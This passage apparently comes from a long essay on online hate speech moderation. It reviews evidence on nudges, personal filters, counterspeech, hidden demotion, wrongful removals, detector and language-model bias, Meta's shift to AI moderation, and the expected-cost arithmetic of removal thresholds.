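A platform can also intervene before anyone sees a post. In a large trial that Grüning and Katsaros describe, Twitter asked people to reconsider when they were about to send an offensive reply. They sent fewer such replies and later wrote fewer offensive tweets. On Nextdoor, showing people a single screen of guidelines as they joined a community reduced the number of comments that members reported.

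A mistaken prompt delays the author by only a few seconds, so a platform can show one at a much lower threshold than it would use for deletion. But the author can ignore it. Prompts are therefore better suited to insults that people write in anger than to organised campaigns, whose members have already thought about what they are doing.

Personal filters let readers choose what they see. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech what controls they wanted on Instagram. The activists answered three rounds of questions, saw a summary of the group's earlier ratings, and finally divided a fixed number of points among the features, which forced them to prioritize. They most wanted filters for conversations, such as comments, and for feeds that an algorithm selects.

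The activists also wanted to be able to check what a filter had caught and reverse its decisions. A hidden message could contain a threat that its target needs to report. Luther and colleagues mention a survey of 984 American adults who preferred personal tools to platform-wide moderation of such content. Neither study tested whether the filters reduce distress.

A personal filter restricts free speech the least of these measures. If it wrongly hides a joke, everyone except the person using the filter can still read it. Members of the targeted group can also set their filters to allow reclaimed slurs that a platform's detector might delete.

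A personal filter protects only the person who uses it. A Muslim woman who hides posts calling for Muslims to leave may be less upset, but her neighbours still read them. Her filter does nothing if the posts make those neighbours less likely to believe her, or help a few of them find each other and plan an attack. She also has to set it up. Simple word filters require users to list every slur and misspelling, although a tool called FilterBuddy can generate the variants and let people share lists.

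### Answering hateful speech

Counterspeech answers hateful speech with more speech and removes nothing. The philosopher Maxime Lepoutre accepts Waldron's claim that hate speech attacks people's dignity, but argues that counterspeech can often protect them better than a ban. One objection is that denying an idea may reinforce it. Someone who replies that Roma people are not thieves, for example, has again mentioned Roma people and theft together. Lepoutre therefore recommends positive counterspeech, which presents an accurate picture of a group without repeating the accusation, and he thinks it works best if people hear it before the hateful message. He also argues that the main objections to counterspeech apply at least as strongly to bans.

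Lawrence worried that the advice to answer hate speech burdens the people it has just attacked. But other people can reply instead, and *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports that several field experiments have found that public replies reduce hateful posts by the people who receive them. Replies come only after someone has found the post, though, and by then it may have spread.

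Jahani and colleagues tested something closer to Lepoutre's advice. They selected 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hatred at least twice, and assigned about half to receive short videos in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better relations. The campaign lasted 20 weeks. Hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to the videos. Fewer than half of that group received a video, and among those who did, the estimated fall was 5.5%. About three-quarters of the effect remained over the next four months.

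The same users also posted 4.6% less overall, so the hateful share of their posts did not fall. The campaign may simply have made X less appealing to them. It also had no statistically significant effect on the users of greatest concern, those who had posted an above-average share of hateful content.

The videos may have done more by shrinking the audience for hateful accounts. Jahani and colleagues looked at 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts the participants had often shared. The more of an account's audience the campaign had targeted, the fewer reposts its hateful content received. The researchers calculate an average reduction of 53% by scaling up the estimated effect of a one-point increase in the targeted share, so the true figure could be quite different.

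Counterspeech thus seems able to reduce hateful posting a little without directly restricting anyone's speech. The evidence does not suggest that it could replace removing a threat or slur aimed at a particular person, and a celebrity's video does not help the person who received it.

### Filters that the author cannot see

Users can recognise prompts and replies for what they are. Platforms often filter posts without telling the author or the reader, and have frequently denied doing it, which is why users trade theories about "shadowbanning". Filtering is milder than deletion because the post survives, but harsher because the author has no decision to contest.

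Suppose a Roma man quotes a slur to describe how a shopkeeper treated him, and the platform shows his post to a tenth of its usual audience. He sees only that few people responded. He can't tell whether a detector misclassified the post or his followers weren't interested, so he has no reason to appeal. If the platform had deleted the post and told him, he would at least have known there was a mistake to correct.

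The DSA's duty to explain restrictions covers demoted posts as well as deleted ones. If Grüning and Katsaros are right about the effect of notice, the duty could make filtering more effective as well as fairer. But notices also help people who want to evade the detector, because they can reword an insult until the notices stop.

Platforms tend to set a lower confidence threshold for filtering posts than for deleting them, so more of the filtering decisions are likely to be wrong. Secrecy matters more as a result, because authors are least likely to discover these mistakes.

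## How much legitimate speech is removed, and whose?

Any count of wrongful removals depends on whether the standard is the law or the platform's rules. Page owners may also add their own rules, so a newspaper could delete a polite comment from its Facebook page for being off topic. Over-removal means removing posts that break neither the law nor the platform's rules. Outsiders can check a deleted post more easily against the law than against the platform's rules, because they can't see how the platform interprets those rules.

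### Lawful comments that disappeared

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University, found in *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) that 87.5% to 99.7% of the deleted comments it sampled in France, Germany and Sweden were lawful.

In each country, the researchers chose the ten largest Facebook pages and ten largest YouTube channels belonging to national media or politicians. For two weeks per country in June and July 2023, they collected comments every eight or ten minutes and noted which ones later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4%) disappeared. Legal experts then assessed the legality of random samples of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in France and Germany, and of all 1,624 deleted comments in Sweden. Native speakers sorted the lawful comments by content.

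| Sample | Share of all comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were lawful | Share of deleted comments that were lawful hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 1.1% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 3.8% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 18.7% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 3.0% |

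In every sample, more than half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion that attacked no one. One was a Swedish woman's account of giving birth without an anaesthetic. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. A detector may have misjudged some of these comments, but some commenters may have had second thoughts, and some page owners may have been enforcing their own rules. Only 15 of the 60 pages and channels published any rules for comments, and ten of those required comments to be relevant to the post.

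The method also misses comments that a platform deleted before the next round of collection. Software probably catches the most blatant posts fastest, so the samples may understate how much illegal speech the platforms removed.

The Future of Free Speech suggests that deleting lawful comments may be a more serious problem than leaving illegal ones up. Its data can't show whether this is true, because nobody checked the 1.2 million comments that stayed up. Extrapolating from the samples, about 2,200 of the deleted comments were illegal. If 1% of the comments left up were illegal, that would be more than 12,000, over five times as many.

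The report also suggests that fear of fines under NetzDG may explain why so much of the speech deleted in Germany was lawful. This fits the YouTube data, where Germany had the highest deletion rate of the three countries, but on Facebook the rate was lower in Germany than in France, which had no such law. The researchers warn against comparing countries, partly because French police killed a 17-year-old during the collection period and the riots that followed made the French debate unusually angry.

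The study shows that most comments deleted from large political comment sections are lawful. But it is a poor measure of how often hate speech detectors make mistakes, because most of the deleted comments had nothing to do with hate speech.

### How detectors go wrong

The people classifying deleted comments sometimes struggled to judge replies because they could not see what the comments were replying to. Detectors often have the same difficulty. A gay man may greet his friends with a slur that others use to insult him. A woman may quote a racist message to show what strangers send her. Someone who writes "Roma people are not thieves" uses almost every word of the accusation. These posts look like hate speech, and only the speaker's identity or purpose makes them acceptable.

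Training can also lead a classifier to flag legitimate posts. If the hateful posts in its training data often mention Muslims, it may give a higher score to any post containing the word "Muslim". *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) cites evidence that swear words cause false positives, as do innocent words that often appear near hate speech.

Early research found that these errors affected some groups more than others. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The bias came from the training data, in which human labellers had rated the dialect itself as more toxic. In 2021 Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues ran the tweets of well-known drag queens through Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. Some of their accounts scored as more toxic than those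 of white nationalists, largely because drag queens trade mock insults and reclaimed slurs with each other.

Language models can take more context into account than these classifiers could, but different models give different results. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems: Perspective, moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models. They built more than 1.3 million English test sentences from templates. Most were hateful sentences that began "All [group] are [insult]" or "Some [group] are [insult]", and nearly all of these went on to encourage hostility, exclusion or harm. They repeated the same insults for each of 125 groups to see how much a score depended on the group alone.

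Sentences attacking "woke people" scored 0.94 on average with Mistral's moderation tool and 0.42 with OpenAI's. Average scores for sentences attacking Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. These scores are not directly comparable because the systems use different thresholds. OpenAI's tool seems to flag sentences that score above about 0.40, and Mistral's seems to flag those above about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would count as hate speech only with OpenAI's. Across all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation, race or gender scored higher than the same attacks based on education or class.

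Friendly sentences are a better test of over-removal. Most systems gave them average scores below 0.02 if they contained no slur, although Perspective and Mistral's tool averaged around 0.1. Scores differed sharply for sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". With anti-Black slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.86 to almost 1, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores from 0.02 to 0.14. Neither result is obviously wrong, because a racist could write the sentence as a taunt and a Black user could write it with affection. A platform's choice between these two systems would determine whether it deleted both posts or left both up.

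The sentences were artificial and had no surrounding conversation, and the four general models date from 2024. Newer models may agree more often, but the research review in *xList-Hate* (2026) still describes marked disagreement between language models and persistent bias.

*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models judge the same words differently depending on the speaker's apparent ethnicity, which was either stated outright or implied, for example through dialect. All four models changed some of their answers. The rate of change varied by ethnicity, and larger models were more consistent. A changed answer isn't always a mistake, because a reclaimed slur is acceptable from some people and not from others. But a model shouldn't label an acceptable post hateful because it is written in a dialect.

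### Errors that fall on the people moderation is meant to protect

A detector that applies the same rule to every post can still remove more harmless posts from one group than from another. Suppose a group of gay users and a group of straight users each write 10,000 harmless posts, and a homophobic slur appears in 300 of the gay users' posts and 30 of the straight users' posts. If the detector wrongly removes one in five harmless posts containing the slur, the gay users lose 60 posts and the straight users lose six.

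People who receive hateful messages also have more reason to write about them. Habibi and colleagues cite research suggesting that moderation may wrongly target people who describe their own encounters with racism. Such removals would silence people whose speech moderation is meant to protect. Alkiviadou (2025) argues in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* that European laws delegating moderation put the right to non-discrimination at risk, as well as free expression.

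The removal of legitimate speech should worry defenders of automated removal at least as much as critics, because the people who lose their posts are often the people the defenders want to help. The scale of the problem is unknown. Researchers have mostly tested how detectors score text, but the number of posts a platform removes also depends on the score it sets as the threshold for removal and on whether a person checks the result.

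### Meta's new systems

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use fewer outside moderators and rely more on advanced AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta trained its language models partly on decisions human reviewers made in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If those reviewers tended to misread a dialect, the models could have learned to do the same.

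Meta claims that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations, but these figures don't give the error rate of either. The systems would make 87 mistakes per 1,000 decisions if reviewers made 100, and 261 if reviewers made 300. The total number of mistakes could also rise even if the rate fell. If a company used cheap software to make 2,000 decisions instead of 1,000, it would make 174 mistakes at the rate of 87 per 1,000, up from the 100 its reviewers had made. The figures also don't isolate hate speech, so the systems could perform worse where context matters most.

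Employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account in November. Besides the missed nuance and wrongful removals, they described "skeleton teams" with half to two-thirds of their former staff, according to Dupré. One employee said that even users who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anybody who can help with a complicated case. Staff had earlier told the Financial Times that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta was introducing them too quickly.

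Both Meta and its employees have a stake in the change. Employees may fear for their jobs, and Meta should save billions a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason. Employees can notice individual mistakes more easily than outsiders can, but their accounts can't show how common those mistakes are. Meta could resolve much of this by publishing error rates for each policy and language.

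### Three political accounts

In autumn 2026, Meta's automated systems restricted the accounts of several prominent political users during election campaigns in Brazil and the United States.

On 17 October, during a national day of protest, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that opposes President Trump. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts in intense bursts (Wallace, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, 2026). Meta also apologised (Business Standard, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*, 2026).

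Ten days later Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time, a week before the election. The notice cited Meta's rules on "account integrity", and the page was back by early the next morning, according to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026).

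The Brazilian dispute was broader. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign told the electoral court that Meta had restricted sharing of some of his posts and favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign also complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais a day. Meta blamed technical errors and denied unequal treatment. Prosecutors replied that the errors differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too.

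None of the reports mentions a hate speech rule. The No Kings suspension came from a security system, and the Florida notice cited an integrity rule. A platform would want such protections even if it had no rule against slurs. To count these cases as a domino effect, critics would need evidence that Meta had taken a system built to remove hateful posts and used it against its own political opponents or someone else's.

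The No Kings suspension was most likely an error, although Meta's change of story gives people some reason to distrust the company. The Brazilian case is harder to judge. If Meta favoured one candidate, that would be political suppression, but the evidence so far does not connect it to the removal of hate speech. The three cases show that even a brief mistake can be harmful, because restoring an account the next morning does not give a campaign back the audience for its rally.

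These users could attract journalists or go to court. Someone with 200 followers who loses a post about racism probably can't, so the lack of a hate speech case among the three is little evidence that such errors are rare.

### What removal does to the discussion

Even a detector that made no mistakes would change what people talk about, unless toxic language were equally common in every topic and on every side. Habibi and colleagues, including Schwarz, tried to measure this change. Schwarz also co-wrote the studies of the Facebook outages and NetzDG, which are some of the best evidence for moderation.

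They used 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American users. A language model converted each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates and place tweets with similar meanings close together. The researchers then deleted the tweets that Perspective had scored above a threshold and calculated how far the remaining cloud of points differed from the original. Their measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, combines the shift in the cloud's average position with the change in its spread. With a single coordinate instead of 768, the formula would be:

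distance = (M₁ − M₂)² / [4(V₁ + V₂)] + ½ ln[(V₁ + V₂) / (2√(V₁V₂))]

M is the average position and V the variance, a measure of spread, before (1) and after (2) the deletions. If five tweets are at positions 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, deleting those at 2 and 8 leaves the average at 5, so the first part of the formula is zero. But removing these outermost tweets cuts the variance from 4 to about 0.67, which gives a distance of 0.18.

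The results were similar for the real tweets. The change in spread accounted for about 96% of the distortion, and the remaining tweets were more alike. Deleting the same number of tweets at random had no such effect.

At a threshold of 0.8, roughly the score of "Refugees are trash", the deletions removed 3% of the tweets. The resulting distortion was about a fifth of the largest that deleting that many tweets could cause. It was about as large as the distortion from deleting four of the discussion's 67 topics at random, which removed 6% of the tweets. The deletions affected insults against politicians most, but they also heavily affected tweets about racism, Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement.

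No topic disappeared, although the comparison with four topics could be read that way. The measure gives all content equal value, so deleting Nazi propaganda would count as a distortion just as deleting a complaint about the police would. "Toxic" is also much broader than "hateful". One example tweet swears at everyone who voted for a candidate, which is rude but does not attack a group characteristic. A hate speech policy would remove a different set of tweets, probably with less distortion. The simulation also leaves out people's reactions. Some users might speak more freely once the abuse had gone, which could widen the discussion again.

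The researchers checked whether the distortion came only from the loss of swearing and insults. They adjusted the coordinates to cancel out differences in toxicity and repeated the deletions. The distortion was somewhat smaller but still substantial, so the deletions had removed some of the discussion's content as well as swearing and insults.

### Rewriting posts instead of removing them

Habibi and colleagues propose using a language model to rewrite toxic posts. They had GPT-4o mini rephrase tweets that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, which lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing the tweets with the new versions distorted the discussion less than deleting them did. The advantage was greatest at lower thresholds, because many of the most toxic tweets contained little besides the insult. The researchers also predicted, from engagement with similar tweets, that the rewritten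 versions would get slightly more likes and retweets than the originals.

Their examples show that whether the rewriting succeeds depends on its goal. One tweet sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz Museum for its hospitality to Jews and added an obscene insult. The model replaced the insult with "I have strong feelings about this topic" but kept the sarcastic thanks. Another tweet proposed putting gay people, Black people and Mexicans on an island together, and the polite version kept that proposal. Perspective would score both rewrites as less toxic, but a Jewish or Black reader might find them just as demeaning as the originals.

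Rewriting a post is also open to objection, because it makes the author appear to have said something they never wrote, whereas deletion takes away their audience. Habibi and colleagues accept that users may find rewriting intrusive or manipulative, and that it is unsuitable for direct threats and defamation. A platform could avoid the worst of this problem by offering the author a milder version before publication, much like the prompts that Twitter tested. Someone who swore in anger might accept the suggestion. Someone who meant the insult would probably decline it, and the platform would again have to decide whether to delete the post.

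## How sure should a detector be before a post is removed?

No detector is always right, so a platform that uses one has to decide how much doubt to accept when it sets the threshold for removing a post. Lowering the threshold removes more hateful posts but also more harmless ones. In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Douek (2021) argues that error is inevitable at the scale of the largest platforms, so people should ask what error rates are reasonable and which kind of error they prefer.

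In one of her examples, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020 to stop profiteering. Its software hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements still got through. A higher threshold for removal would probably have helped both the volunteers and the scammers.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a detector estimates that a post has a probability p of being hateful. If the platform removes the post, there is a chance of 1 − p that it has removed permitted speech. If it leaves the post up, there is a chance of p that it has missed a violation. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrongful removal (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Then:

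expected cost of removing the post = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of leaving it up = p × c_FN

Removal is the better choice when leaving the post up has the higher expected cost, which simplifies to:

remove if p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. Setting a threshold therefore involves a moral judgement about how bad each mistake is. A platform that deletes posts at 0.95 is acting as if a wrongful removal were 19 times as bad as a miss, even if nobody at the company has thought about it that way.

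Douek points out that First Amendment law makes an extreme version of this judgement. She quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely's summary of the doctrine, "that false-positives are not to be tolerated". The worse a wrongful removal is considered to be, the closer the threshold in the formula gets to 1, a level of certainty no detector could reach. Douek thinks platforms have moved towards proportionality, which means weighing speech against other interests and requiring stronger justification for more severe restrictions.

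The rule can also set a threshold for hiding a post instead of deleting it. Suppose hiding does a third of the damage of deletion when the platform is wrong, and prevents two-thirds of the harm when it is right. If wrongly deleting a post does nine times as much harm as leaving a hateful one up, the threshold for hiding is 3 / (3 + 0.67), or about 0.82, compared with 0.9 for deletion.

This assumes that the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 are hateful. Many scores measure something else. Perspective's toxicity score, for example, reflects how readers would react to a text, not how likely it is to break a rule.

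A score can also lose its calibration when a company starts using the detector on real posts. Suppose its developers tested it on a collection in which half the posts were hateful and found that, among posts scored 0.9, there were nine hateful ones for every permitted one. On a platform where only one post in a thousand is hateful, there would be nine hateful posts for every 999 permitted ones at that score, so the probability that such a post is hateful would be less than 1%.

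### Why rare violations are hard to remove

Imagine a platform with 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 are hateful. It can choose between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Share of permitted posts flagged | 1% | 0.02% |
| Hateful posts removed | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Permitted posts removed | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 66.7% |
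| Hateful posts left up | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The lower threshold flags only 1% of permitted posts, but because the platform has 999 permitted posts for every hateful one, it makes about 12 wrongful removals for each correct one. Raising the threshold prevents 97,902 wrongful removals and leaves up another 4,000 hateful posts. Someone should prefer the lower threshold only if they think leaving up a hateful post is more than 24 times as bad as removing a permitted one.

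Even the higher threshold may be too low. If a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful removal as 9, the higher threshold causes 23,982 units of harm, while removing nothing causes only 10,000. A platform that accepts those weights should raise the threshold further or stop deleting posts automatically. If the two mistakes are equally bad, however, the higher threshold causes 7,998 units of harm and is better than removing nothing.

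### Why a precision target is not enough

A company might promise that 95% of its removals will be correct. Suppose it removes 900 posts that each have a 0.99 probability of being hateful and 100 that each have a probability of 0.60. It can expect 891 of the first group and 60 of the second to be hateful, so 95.1% of its removals would be correct. The company would meet its target, but it can expect about 40 of the 100 less certain removals to be wrong. If wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as leaving a hateful one up, the company should have left all 100 of those posts up.

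Unlike a threshold, which applies to each post, a precision target applies to the average, so correct removals in easy cases can offset mistakes in doubtful ones. Averaging also limits what anyone can learn from company-wide figures. Meta reports that its enforcement precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. If one in ten Facebook removals were for hate speech, precision could be only 73% on hate speech and 93% on everything else, and still average 91%.

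### What detectors achieve on ordinary posts

Researchers have usually tested detectors on collections with a much higher proportion of hate speech than a platform has. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead used random samples of tweets from 21 September 2022. The researchers took 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all, and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

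The study tested Perspective, two small language models (Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B) and the most popular open-source classifiers. It scored them on average precision, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. A detector that ranked every hateful tweet above every other tweet would score 100%. The detectors averaged 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on older research collections and 9.4% on the random tweets. Perspective scored 38% in French and 10% in English. The best detector did not achieve more than 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any language or country.

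Ordinary rudeness was one major reason the detectors made mistakes. Insults that attacked no group were at least 2.5 times as common as hate speech in every sample, and they use much of the same vocabulary. Quoted hate speech also misled the detectors.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of the same day, covering 540,000 tweets and including a more capable language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It also found no threshold with both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 could find a large share of the hateful tweets, but only with very low precision.

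The instructions may explain some of GPT-5.1's mistakes. The researchers told it to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the human annotators looked for incitement or direct attacks. The model also had to answer with a single digit, without seeing the surrounding conversation. A platform could give a model better instructions and more context, and developers have released stronger models since, so the result is a poor guide to how well language models can perform. It is still a good reason not to let one delete posts based on a short prompt.

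Accuracy figures can hide this kind of weakness. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 133 posts from the social network Bluesky and reported 97.7% accuracy. The model found one of the three hateful posts and flagged one harmless post, so a program that flagged nothing would have been equally accurate. The paper acknowledges that three hateful posts are too few to measure the model's recall.

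Detectors are much better at ranking posts than at classifying them as hateful or not. In the 2026 study, about half the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. A platform can therefore use a detector to choose which posts people should check.

Adding human review to the threshold rule shows when a post is worth checking. Suppose a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 9, a missed hateful post as a loss of 1, and a human review as a loss of 0.3, and that the review is always right. To minimize expected loss, the platform should leave a post up if the probability that it is hate speech is below 0.30, remove it automatically if the probability is above about 0.97, and send it to a reviewer otherwise. A smaller loss per review would widen the range for human review, and less reliable reviews would narrow it.

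Tonneau and colleagues estimated what such a system would cost, assuming that three people would review each tweet and that the platform would act soon after the tweet appeared. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. This is cheaper than finding 80% of the hateful tweets, because 11% of them attracted 80% of the early engagement. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, the same system would prevent about a quarter of the engagement on average, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

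Twitter did much less than this in practice, whatever its detectors could do. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets had disappeared only slightly more often than tweets that weren't hateful, and scams were far more likely to disappear. Twitter changed owners during those five months, but the researchers attribute most of the result to the previous management.

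### What happened when Meta demanded more confidence

The best-known recent change of threshold came in January 2025, when Meta decided to require much higher confidence before its filters removed posts. Zuckerberg said "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals. At the same time, Meta began to rely more on user reports and narrowed its rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* says the new hate speech rules allow posts that target immigrants and LGBTQ people. Because Meta made these changes together, nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of the higher threshold.

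In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong, not counting its action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then raised its thresholds, required several layers of review for some removals and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. By the end of March it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

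Some of that improvement came from removing less. Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). If a company halves its removals and its precision stays the same, it also halves its mistakes. Meta's precision seems to have improved more modestly, from between 80% and 90% in December 2024 to just over 90% in mid-2026, though the two estimates may not cover the same types of content.

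Many mistakes remain. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* says Meta counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, across all policies.

It is harder to tell how much more hateful content people now see. Meta measures prevalence, an estimate of how often people encounter content that breaks its rules, and reported little change in early 2025 apart from small increases in bullying and graphic violence on Facebook. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, objects that the new policies also changed how Meta assesses and reports violations. Suppose 100 posts in every million broke the old rules, and the new rules permit 40 of them. Measured prevalence would fall to 60 per million even if users saw the same posts. If it stayed at 100, posts that Meta still forbids would have become two-thirds more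 common.

Future figures may be no easier to compare. Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If it uses similar systems to find violations and to estimate how many it missed, both could overlook the same posts.

Outside groups have reported worse results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Such a large increase is hard to dismiss, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of Meta's policy from those of changes in American politics, and lawmakers attract more abuse than most users.

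The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested what happens when users report violations. In January and February 2026 it reported 253 Instagram accounts and posts that it considered hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News (2026). The ADL chose the examples and decided that they broke the rules, so Meta might dispute some of them. The test also doesn't show whether Instagram did better before 2025. Still, Meta now relies more on user reports, so a low response to them is a serious problem.

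Meta has clearly reduced its wrongful removals. It has probably also left more hateful posts up, as Zuckerberg predicted, but its own figures cannot show how many. Without that number, even people who agree on how bad each kind of mistake is cannot check whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

### Whose labels count?

The threshold rule treats hatefulness as a fact the detector is unsure of, but people often disagree about a post even after reading it carefully. In the HateDay samples, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets were plainly harmless and so easy to agree on. Tonneau and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.50, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

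Disagreement was greater among the tweets flagged as hateful. In one analysis of 423 such tweets, all three annotators had flagged 103, two had flagged 151 and only one had flagged the remaining 169. A detector that removed exactly those 423 tweets would have a precision of 100% if one annotator's vote is enough to make a tweet hateful, 60% if a majority is necessary and 24% if the vote must be unanimous.

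The definition matters as much as the annotators. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and found that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, about two-thirds of them political attacks. The 2026 study, by the same researchers, followed Twitter's policy, which covered characteristics such as race, religion and gender, and found 74 hateful tweets in a German sample of 30,000, or 0.25%. A detector that removed the tweet about the Greens would be right only under HateDay's definition.

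A detector's score of 0.6 can mean two different things. The detector may be unsure what a post says, in which case more context or a better model could settle the matter. Or it may be that about six people in ten would call the post hateful. A better detector would still give that post 0.6, so the platform has to decide whose view prevails.

### Equal thresholds and unequal losses

Poor calibration is one reason detectors make more mistakes about some groups than others. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested Claude and several Llama-based models in English, French and Greek. Both types of model had lower precision in Greek, where they tended to flag too many texts as hateful. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of hate speech in English but only 70% in Greek, a platform should adjust the Greek scores or set a higher threshold for them.

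Even a perfectly calibrated detector can wrongly remove more posts from one group than from another. Suppose two forums have 10,000 posts each, and one of them serves a frequently abused minority. In that forum, 1,000 posts each have a 0.92 probability of being hateful, perhaps because members often quote the insults they receive. In the other forum, only 100 posts have that probability. All the remaining posts are certainly harmless. With a threshold of 0.9, the platform wrongly removes 80 posts from the minority's forum and eight from the other, although the evidence for each removal was equally strong.

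The platform could raise the threshold for the minority's forum above 0.92 to protect its members' harmless posts, but that would also leave up 920 hateful posts where abuse is most common. It could avoid that choice by sending the 1,000 posts to human reviewers who understand how the group's members talk to each other.

### Threats, insults and large audiences

The threshold should also depend on what the post says, because missing a threat to burn down a mosque is far worse than missing an insult. If missing a threat is four times as bad as wrongly removing a post, the formula gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, for suspected threats. The same platform could keep a threshold of 0.9 for insults. Meta made a similar distinction in 2025 when it kept using its filters to search for illegal and high-severity violations.

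But a threshold of 0.2 means accepting that four out of five posts just above it are harmless. Flagged posts can easily be mostly harmless. When Tonneau and colleagues searched the full day's 375 million tweets and retweets for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to exterminate Muslims or kill Jews, they found 90 matches. Only five were genuine violent hate, so a platform that deleted every match would have been wrong 94% of the time.

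Douek's idea of proportionality suggests that a platform could hide a suspected threat immediately and have someone check it within minutes. A short delay does less damage to a harmless post than deletion does, and it still stops a real threat from spreading.

If a larger audience makes both kinds of mistake ten times as harmful, the threshold for removal should stay the same, because it depends on the ratio between the two harms. A hateful post that stays up does more harm when more people see it, and wrongly removing a popular post deprives more people of something they wanted to read. Getting the decision right matters more for popular posts, which is a good reason to send them to human reviewers first.

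### Who should choose the number?

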